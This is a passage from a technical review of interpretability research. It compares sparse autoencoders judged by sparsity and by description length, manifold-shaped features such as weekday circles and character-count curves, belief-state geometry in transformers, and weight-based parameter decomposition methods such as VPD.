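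Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy example to work out when splitting is worthwhile. Two features, A and B, are each either on or off. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. The three-latent version always has the lower L0, since it uses one latent instead of two when A and B occur together.

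To compare description lengths, they charge for each latent separately. A latent that is on with probability p costs, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose A and B are each on for 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both are on for 1% of tokens. If they are strongly correlated, both might be on for 8%.

| Both on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
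|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Adding the extra latent lowers L0 in both rows, but it shortens the description only when the combination is common. This matches the intuition that a dictionary should include frequent phrases but not chance combinations of words.

Standard SAE training has no such threshold. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a pair of latents, that the L1 penalty and TopK favour splitting whenever the reconstruction is equally good. They also favour absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. The reason is the same as in the earlier (3, 4) example, where a single latent of 5 had a lower penalty than two latents of 3 and 4. Both methods apply to one input at a time, so they don't account for how useful a latent would be on many other inputs. *C²R*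 adds a term that encourages consistent use of latents across a batch.

Description length also gives a reason to arrange features in a hierarchy. Suppose 10% of tokens refer to animals and half of those refer to birds. An ordinary SAE can minimise L0 with one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which takes 0.573 bits. If the sender instead states whether the token refers to an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird, the code takes 0.569 bits. The difference is tiny here, but Ayonrinde and colleagues find that the hierarchical code is always shorter. It is also less sparse, with an average L0 of 0.15 instead of 0.10, so a sparsity penalty would discourage it.

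### Choosing an SAE by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and rounded the latents to about 5 bits each. Then they calculated how many bits each SAE needed.

In narrow SAEs with many active latents, the latents were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, and most of the bits encoded their values. In very wide and sparse SAEs, the latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, and specifying which ones were active took many bits. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes, general enough to appear in several digits but large enough to be recognisable.

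This result is encouraging because the criterion includes nothing about strokes. But these SAEs described the images themselves, not the activations of a network trained to recognize them. The experiment therefore shows that short descriptions can pick out sensible parts of the data, but not that they can pick out the variables a model uses.

The method is also expensive, since it requires training many SAEs to select one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest putting the description length into the training loss instead. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets a related loss in this way:

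‖X − DR‖² + λ₁‖R‖₁ + Σₖ‖rₖ‖∞

X contains the data, D the dictionary and R the latents for every data point. The first two terms are the usual error and L1 penalty. In the last term, ‖rₖ‖∞ is the largest absolute value that latent k takes on any data point. A latent that reaches 1 on a single input therefore adds as much to this term as one that reaches 1 on a thousand inputs. This penalizes adding an entry to the dictionary, which discourages entries that are rarely useful.

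### Colour and shape

The coloured shapes from earlier are a harder case for both criteria. Suppose colour and shape are independent factors, each with n elements, k of which are active at a time. A factored dictionary then has 2k of its 2n latents active. In a dictionary of combinations, every active colour pairs with every active shape, so k² of its n² latents are active.

For k = 1, the combinations have an L0 of 1 and the factors have an L0 of 2, so sparsity favours combinations. For k = 2, both have an L0 of 4. For k = 3, the combinations have an L0 of 9 and the factors have an L0 of 6, so sparsity favours factors. An SAE could therefore learn "red square" as a single latent in one layer and "red" and "square" as separate latents in another, just because the number of active elements differs.

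Neither result shows which representation the model uses. For k = 1, the activation for a red square may be the sum of a "red" direction and a "square" direction. Later layers could read the colour and shape separately, or have neurons that respond specifically to red squares. These cases differ in the later layers' weights but have the same activation, so an SAE trained on that activation can't distinguish them.

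Counting bits doesn't solve this problem. With 100 colours, 100 shapes and k = 1, choosing one of 10,000 combinations takes 13.3 bits, and choosing two of 200 factors takes 14.3. The combinations save about one bit per token but require 9,800 more dictionary entries. If each entry has 768 numbers at 7 bits each, the extra entries take about 53 million bits. The factored description is therefore shorter only for datasets of up to about 53 million tokens, even though the model is the same whatever the size of the dataset.

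### The choice of code

One objection is that description length depends on the code. In the colour example, choosing any two of the 200 factors allows for impossible pairs, such as two colours. A code that always sends one colour and one shape needs only 13.3 bits, the same as for the combinations. The factored dictionary then gives the shorter total description for any number of tokens.

The threshold for feature splitting has the same weakness, because it comes from a code that encodes each latent separately and so ignores correlations between them. When A and B are both on for 8% of tokens, a code that describes them jointly uses about 0.680 bits with either dictionary. With the joint code, the extra latent makes the dictionary larger without shortening the description.

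Allowing any code would make the problem worse. A language model's activations follow exactly from its weights and its input, so one can describe them by sending the model and the text. A GPT-2 token takes at most 15.6 bits. The model's 124 million parameters, at 16 bits each, add about 2 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. This description is exact and takes less than 18 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE, but it only lets someone run GPT-2 and doesn't explain how GPT-2 works.

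Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require explanations to be both short and independently additive, meaning that one can understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could understand it if every pair needed its own explanation. Requiring additivity excludes "run GPT-2", but it also means that the choice of explanation depends heavily on a judgment about what people can understand, made before anyone counts bits.

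The best reply to the objection is that L0 depends on a code too. It assigns the same length to every active latent and none to the dictionary, whatever its size. Description length at least makes such assumptions explicit, so researchers can vary them and check whether their conclusions change. Fel and colleagues did this with DINOv3, a vision model. To decide how much error to allow, they made its activations coarser until performance on other tasks suffered. Image classification still worked with about 80% of the variance left, but depth estimation needed about 90%. They then compared three kinds of dictionary at four levels of error. Small groups of directions generally gave shorter descriptions than single directions, but the best group size varied, and the researchers regard only this general pattern as reliable.

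A short and accurate code may still have latents that are hard to interpret. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) measures length by the number of active latents and doesn't count the dictionary. In their simplified setting, if each latent stands for only one concept, the average number of active latents plus the average error equals the average number of concepts present. Suppose three concepts always occur together. An SAE with two active latents that each stand for one concept must leave out the third, for an error of 1. If one of the latents combines two concepts, the error falls to zero. The benefit of mixing concepts therefore depends on how often they occur together in the data.

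In a 2023 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers proposed that features might be the simplest way to factor a network's activations, but said that sparse factorizations might only be "a convenient lens". The same caution applies to short descriptions, because activations can contain patterns that the model ignores. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and processes them separately, but y happens to equal x² in all the data. The shortest description of its activations would use only x, although the model computes with both. MDL can make better use of the activations than L0 does, but finding the variables the model computes with also requires information about how the model uses its activations. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey discusses one response, which is to look for a short description of the mechanisms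 in the weights instead.

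## The case that the basic units are shapes in activation space

Fel and colleagues found that small groups of directions usually describe a vision model's activations more briefly than single directions do. One possible reason is that a single direction is too small a unit. Some researchers think the right unit is often a shape, such as a circle or a curve, whose points stand for the values of one variable. They usually call such a shape a manifold. For example, an SAE might have one latent for each day of the week, but its list of latents wouldn't show that Tuesday's direction lies between Monday's and Wednesday's. A model could use this arrangement to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

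A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can still recover positions on it. Treating shapes as the basic units therefore requires dropping only the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional.

### Circles for days and months

Two coordinates are enough to describe any point in a plane, so it isn't obvious when to call something one two-dimensional feature rather than two ordinary ones. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose a test. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits in one of two ways:

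- Its parts are independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- Its parts never occur together. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction.

A unit circle can't be split into two independent coordinates, or into two that are never nonzero together. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, but if the first is 0, the second is 1 or −1. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and they stay dependent however the axes are rotated. Both are also nonzero at almost every point.

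Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit within a narrow band around a straight line. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, the mixture index is 2/7, since a line can pass through at most two of them. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

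To find candidate shapes, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups, those for days, months and years of the 20th century all ranked in the top 28. The points in each of these three groups lay in order around a circle. The researchers could not say why they didn't find more interpretable examples.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They fitted a plane in the model's activations where day number a sits at (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)). They then moved the point for one day to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing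 the whole activation, so the two coordinates in the plane carried nearly all the information about the day that the task required.

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions right, about as many as it would by guessing. So finding a circle doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete account of how a model computes with a shape. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. Its input consists only of tokens, so it has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

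Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Ten latents from a sparse dictionary cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and about two are active for most counts. When the researchers replaced the point for one count with the point for another, the model's prediction of whether to break the line changed.

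A curve is a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and putting all the counts along one direction, which would leave the points either too close together to distinguish or spread over a huge range of lengths.

The curve also makes it easy to compare two counts. As a simplified example, put a count of n characters at an angle of 2n degrees on a circle, and do the same for line widths. If an attention head uses the count as its query and the width as its key, and rotates the count by 10° before taking their dot product, its score for a count n and a width w is

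cos(2(w − n)° − 10°)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters are left, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. With 30 characters left, it is 0.64. A single direction can't do this, because the score would be proportional to the character count times the line width (n × w). At a count of 45, the score would be twice as high for a width of 100 as for a width of 50, even though the wider line has 55 characters left instead of 5.

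Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something similar. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and the matching line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its query and key matrices, the direction for a count has a similarity of almost 1 with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

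Finally, the model stores the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same mechanism. Describing it with latents requires many separate pieces and connections, which they call a "complexity tax". But they found the curve by first tracing the latents, after making little progress without them. Curves are also harder to find when researchers don't already know which variable to look for.

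### Why an SAE cuts a circle into pieces

An SAE with one latent active at a time can only reconstruct points along its dictionary directions. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle and the latents' directions are evenly spaced. Adding latents divides the circle more finely and lowers the average squared error, from 18% of the activation's squared length with 4 latents to 5% with 8 and 0.8% with 20.

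If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120° apart can reconstruct the whole circle exactly. But a point halfway between two of these directions requires an activation of 1 on each latent, for an L1 penalty of 2. With 20 evenly spaced directions, the penalty halfway between neighbours is only 1.01. An L1 penalty therefore also favours many latents, although the circle has only two dimensions.

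In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a shape. It captures the shape if the same small group of latents reconstructs all of it, and tiles the shape if different latents cover different regions. They found that real SAEs often mix the two, with redundant latents that are hard to interpret individually. In a test with known shapes in 128 dimensions, an SAE with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about 4 latents were active. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when more were active, several latents duplicated one another. The sparsity a researcher chooses therefore partly determines whether a circle looks like one object or many.

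Tiling could explain some common problems with SAEs. Rotating all 20 directions in the example by 9° gives different latents with the same average error, so two training runs could divide the same circle differently. Steering with a single latent can also fail. If one day is at (1, 0), adding its direction to the opposite point, (−1, 0), gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day.

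One solution is to recombine the latents that each capture part of a shape. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and recovered the known shapes from these groups. They argue that grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, isn't always enough.

Fel and colleagues changed the dictionary instead. Their method limits how many groups of latents are active, but lets the latents within an active group take any values, including negative ones. On artificial mixtures of shapes, it explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The mixtures matched the method's assumptions, so the result shows what the method can recover if real activations have the same structure.

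### The geometry each encoder assumes

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE encoder assumes concepts have a particular geometry and can miss those that don't. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent, for example, is active only on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts form clusters at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, any such latent that is active for the middle cluster is also active for at least one of the others.

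TopK relies on concepts pointing in different directions. If its encoder has no biases, doubling or tripling an activation scales every latent's value equally and preserves their order, so the clusters at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction all activate the same latents. TopK also uses at most k latents for each activation, so with k = 2 it can't fully reconstruct a concept that varies in five dimensions.

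Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE that measures how far an activation is from learned example points, called prototypes. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3, an activation at 2 has squared distances of 1, 0 and 1. SpaDE converts these distances into latents that are nonnegative and sum to one, here 0, 1 and 0. In tests on artificial clusters, its latents matched concepts that ReLU and JumpReLU latents could not isolate. The older designs showed similar problems on a small language model and a vision model.

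"Missing" a concept here usually means that no single latent matches it. Two ReLU latents with thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5 together identify the middle cluster, since only the first is active there. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry. The argument is therefore stronger against reading latents one at a time than against using SAEs at all. For the same reason, failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

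### Predicting the shape in advance

Researchers found the circles and the counting curve by examining trained models. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) instead used a theory of optimal prediction to work out what shape should appear.

The theory starts with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens. To predict future tokens as well as possible, the observer needs to track the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

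One of Shai and colleagues' example processes repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its hidden states are S₀, S₁ and S_R, named after what comes next, and each has probability 1/3 at first. Suppose the first token is 0. The process can't have been in S₁, which always emits 1. It was either in S₀, which always emits 0, and is now in S₁, or in S_R, which emits 0 half the time, and is now in S₀. The first case has weight 1/3 and the second has weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the total weight gives S₁ a probability of 2/3 and S₀ a probability of 1/3.

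In general, if η is the current belief and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. Applying this rule gives:

| Tokens seen | Belief (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
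|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

The beliefs in the first row and the last two give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A model that treated these beliefs as identical would lose information it needs one step later, so it benefits from keeping them separate even though training scores only its next-token predictions.

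Because the three probabilities sum to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For this process, the beliefs can fall on only seven points. For another three-state process, called Mess3, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on tokens from Mess3 and used linear regression to predict the belief from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they shuffled the beliefs across inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

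In a second process, every third token depends on whether the two random tokens before it differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations of these beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

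*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that the probability of any future sequence is a weighted sum of the entries in the belief, which is a good reason to store beliefs linearly. But linear storage isn't necessary. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. They didn't identify how their trained models update beliefs.

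### From small processes to language

These processes have only three to five hidden states. A complete model of language would need far more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a transformer could only store its belief states in compressed form.

Factoring is one way to compress beliefs about several variables. Ten independent variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but if the beliefs about them are also independent, two numbers per variable are enough to describe those beliefs, or 20 in total. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that beliefs about two interacting agents stay independent if they start that way. Transformers trained on such interactions represented the two beliefs separately.

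Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for beliefs in six open language models that had not been trained for the task. They prompted the models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, and linear regression recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. These high values are weaker evidence than they seem, because in three of the four families of processes, activations from sequences with little or no dependence between tokens also gave surprisingly high values. But the full sequences usually did better, by an amount that tracked the theory's predictions.

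Changing the represented belief at the last ten tokens shifted the models' predictions towards what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. However, next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the shift could come only from changing the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well.

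The evidence from more natural text is modest. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text whose content depended on eight hidden states arranged in a ring. The model's activations predicted beliefs about the hidden state better than did the activations of a control model that had seen the same states but not learned how one follows another. The difference in R² was only about 0.08.

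Belief geometry doesn't settle whether features are sparse. A fully certain belief such as (0, 0, 1) has one nonzero entry, while an uncertain one such as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has three. The code could therefore become sparser as more context reduces uncertainty, even if the features stay the same.

Beliefs also connect each activation to earlier ones. Once an observer of the 0-1-random process knows the hidden state, the belief moves around the triangle's corners in a fixed order. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately and does not use such patterns. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two alternatives: Bhalla and colleagues' temporal SAEs favour features that change smoothly over a sequence, and Lubana and colleagues separate what the context predicts from what is new. Smoothness seems a sensible assumption for a text's topic but a poor one for the 0-1-random process, whose state changes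 at every token.

### Many shapes, few at a time

Defenders of sparsity can accept all these shapes. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the few shapes in use

where mᵢ is a point on shape i. If every shape is a single ray, this is the original picture of sparse features. Engels and colleagues propose a similar generalisation of superposition. The number of active shapes can then be small even when an SAE needs several latents for each one. Ten active curves with three latents apiece would give an L0 of 30.

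Fel et al. and Bhalla et al. present this formula as a hypothesis about real networks. Some shapes are in use most of the time. The character count, for example, has a value at every token of wrapped text, and Gurnee et al. describe its subspace as densely active. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to count the shapes in use on ordinary text, including those they didn't set out to find.

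Defenders can also keep single directions as the units and explain the shapes by similarities between features. To show how this could work, Gurnee and colleagues start with 150 vectors arranged in a loop, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. The best approximation in five dimensions is a rippled curve much like those in language models. In the language of superposition, the ripples are interference between features.

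If a circle is a continuous variable, points between Monday and Tuesday should occur naturally and mean something, but they needn't if it consists of seven related features. Engels and colleagues found some support for continuity, since "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Bhalla and colleagues also found that steering from one day to another changed a model's output smoothly.

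*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering around the circle changed the output smoothly in a late layer, but in layer 2 the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3°, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" had similar effects. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

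The points between the days didn't represent uncertainty either. When a prompt described a flight as usually on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven.

This is good evidence that weekdays behave more like seven related features than like a continuous ring. Their arrangement could still matter, because a model could use the order of the seven points for arithmetic. But Gupta and colleagues cite work on cyclic concepts in which the model had a circle and did not calculate with it. They also caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature might give a different result.

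The counting curve is a better candidate for a unit, because the same attention head compares counts with many different line widths. One could test this by fitting a single rotation to some widths and using it to predict the head's scores for others. If the predictions were accurate, the rotation would summarise a computation that a list of latents can describe only through many separate connections. The rotation comes from the head's query and key matrices, so the unit being tested would be partly in the weights that act on the activations.

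## The case that the basic units are pieces of the weights

Some researchers think that all the basic units of a network are pieces of its weights, as an attention head's rotation is. In their view, activations show the results of a computation on one input, while the computation lies in the weights and the nonlinear functions between them. So they try to split the weights into pieces that each do one job. This avoids some of the problems of SAEs but still relies on sparsity, because the method looks for pieces that matter on only some inputs.

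### What activations leave open

Critics of methods that study only activations distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the numbers in a layer, from features of the model, which later layers use. They give four reasons why an SAE may find features of the activations but miss features of the model.

Activations inherit patterns from the data, whether or not the model uses them. In an earlier example, y always equalled x², but the model processed x and y separately. The critics expect this to be common, because text reflects countless regularities of the world and a model of limited size can use only some of them. Fully explaining the activations could therefore be harder than fully explaining the model. Looking at a layer's input and output together doesn't always solve this problem. For example, if a layer only rotates a plane and the data lie on a curve in that plane,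 a transcoder, which imitates the layer with a sparse dictionary, could split the curve into pieces even though the layer applies the same rotation to every point.

Even when the model uses a pattern, an SAE may divide it up differently than the model does. Suppose the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions, and later layers read it through 100 directions, many crowded around one stretch where small differences matter. An SAE with 500 latents places them wherever they reduce its own loss, which doesn't depend on later layers. Its latents might all have sensible labels, yet few would match the model's directions. An SAE can also miss composition. In the coloured shapes example, the activations are the same whether later layers read colour and shape separately or together.

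The least obvious reason is that computing a function with neurons creates by-products. For example, three neurons can approximate the square of x:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

This is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At x = 3, the neurons output 3, 2 and 1, and the weights 1, 2 and 2 combine these into 9. The next layer uses only the direction (1, 2, 2), but the activations alone don't reveal that direction, because they would be the same if the next layer had the weights (1, 0, 0) and read x itself.

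In this small case, anyone can find the direction by looking at the next layer's weights. Finding it is much harder in the critics' larger example, where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions of rarely active inputs, using ten neurons for each function. Each function then occupies ten dimensions, but later layers may use only one of them. The other nine would be by-products that are active on related inputs, so latents that represent them could look interpretable without matching anything the model uses.

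### Replies from defenders of activations

One reply is that researchers can check a feature by editing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. The critics accept this as some evidence, but it requires knowing what the right change would be, and a direction close to the model's own would pass almost as well. An edit can also create a route that the model never uses, as in the three-number example. Still, a reliable test would be useful even if it couldn't find features itself, because researchers could use it to choose between methods that can.

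Defenders also argue that a dictionary can be useful without matching the model's own. If an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle" but none for "red", we can add up their effects to learn what redness does. Critics answer that the same is true of neurons, which contain all the information in a layer and can express any feature in the right combination. Finding that combination is the whole task, and if it requires looking at later layers, activations alone were not enough. This answer is convincing if the goal is to explain a computation, but less so if the goal is to learn which concepts a model represents, because we learn more about that from a labelled latent than from an unlabelled neuron.

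A compromise is to keep the activations but add information about later layers. In the example of the square, the gradient of the output with respect to the three neurons is (1, 2, 2) whenever all three are connected as above, so a method that recorded gradients would find the direction immediately. However, researchers who have tried training with such gradients say the training is very sensitive to its settings.

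Any explanation has to refer to data at some point, because the same weights could be harmless or dangerous depending on what their inputs stand for. The critics' alternative splits the weights into pieces and uses data to find out when each piece matters. They don't claim to have proved that activation-only methods must fail.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and writes it as a sum of components:

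θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + …

Each component has one number for every weight in the model, so two components can share a weight. If a weight is 0.7, one component might contribute 0.5 and another 0.2. The components have to add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. On any input, as few components as possible should be necessary, and removing the rest should not change the output.

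Braun, Sharkey and others introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. Each component was as large as the network itself, so 1,000 components took up 1,000 times as much memory. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report that APD was impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to settings. Their method, SPD, could handle slightly larger networks and was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. It also avoided shrinkage, which had made APD's components too small.

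In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended SPD to a complete language model and called the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Like SPD, VPD saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads, and U_c is the direction it writes. For example, if V is (1, 0) and U is (2, 1), the subcomponent reads 3 from the input (3, 5) and writes (6, 3). On the input (0, 5), it reads 0 and writes nothing, so removing it has no effect. The units are still tied to directions in activation space, specifically those that the weights read and write. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method describe computations on features in superposition.

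An extra term holds whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the total equals W exactly. The loss keeps this leftover small, and the method treats it as unnecessary on every input. Subcomponents from different matrices can be grouped into larger components, but Bushnaq and colleagues found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping.

### Deciding which pieces are in use

A second network predicts how much each subcomponent matters at each token. This prediction, g, is the subcomponent's causal importance. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay fully on, and if g is 0, it should be possible to remove it completely or partly. To test the prediction, VPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

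m = g + (1 − g)r

The number r can be anything from 0 to 1, so a subcomponent with g = 0.2 gets a mask between 0.2 and 1. VPD runs the model with the masked weights and compares its predictions with the original model's. SPD chooses r at random. VPD does too, but it also uses an optimiser to search for the values of r that change the predictions most.

Without the minimality loss, the second network could assign high importance to every subcomponent and pass every test. The loss prevents this by adding up |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents. During training, p falls gradually from 2 to 0.4. By the end, an importance of 0.1 adds about 0.4 to the sum instead of 0.01, so the sum is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

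The minimality loss doesn't favor giving two unrelated jobs separate subcomponents. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses, s, roughly as s log₂(1 + s). One subcomponent that matters on 500 tokens incurs a penalty of about 4,480, while two that matter on 250 tokens each incur about 3,990 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate this penalty by description length, since a piece used more often has to be specified more precisely, but they say they aren't confident it is the best measure of simplicity.

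### Why every combination has to work

Removing all the seemingly unimportant subcomponents at once and checking the output can miss some that matter, because their effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. VPD counts both as important because the network depends on their balance.

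The stricter test also prevents a mistake that SAEs can make. Suppose a matrix copies any point in a plane, and the input is (3, 4). Two subcomponents, one for each axis, copy it correctly, and both are in use. A single subcomponent that reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8) would also return (3, 4), so a decomposition could use just one subcomponent at a time by having a different one for every input. In the same way, a single slanted latent gave an SAE a lower sparsity penalty than two axis latents.

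The shortcut fails with VPD because the test can switch unimportant subcomponents on as well as off, so each one has to be harmless wherever it is unimportant. Another of these invented subcomponents, made for the input (4, 3), reads and writes along (0.8, 0.6). If it is on while the input is (3, 4), it adds (3.84, 2.88), and the total is (6.84, 6.88) instead of (3, 4).

This also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should explain the output on both. Otherwise, a decomposition could be a lookup table with one entry per input, and its explanations would not combine into an account of the network.

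Random masks rarely include the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversarial search, decompositions that passed the random test could still predict worse than random guessing under a badly chosen mask.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were important at each token.

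They measured how much worse the model performs when it runs on these pieces. For each result, the last column of the table gives the share of the training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
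| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The important subcomponents alone make a working language model, but a clearly worse one. The subcomponents labeled unimportant also matter when an adversary chooses which ones to remove. The KL divergence between the masked and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps, by which point the predictions had broken down.

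VPD at first seemed to beat transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD had a lower loss at the same sparsity under all three ways of counting active parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer separately. When both trained on the final output, VPD no longer did better. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 in the conditions they had trained for, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

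The transcoders had been trained on activations from the original model. When they instead received activations already altered by transcoders in earlier layers, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, while the increase from VPD hardly changed. This suggests that the transcoders had learned solutions specific to one setup, and that VPD had stayed closer to what each MLP does.

The results on feature splitting favour VPD more clearly. With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. With VPD, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold, although "in use" was defined slightly differently. In one small transcoder, 57% of the latents had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

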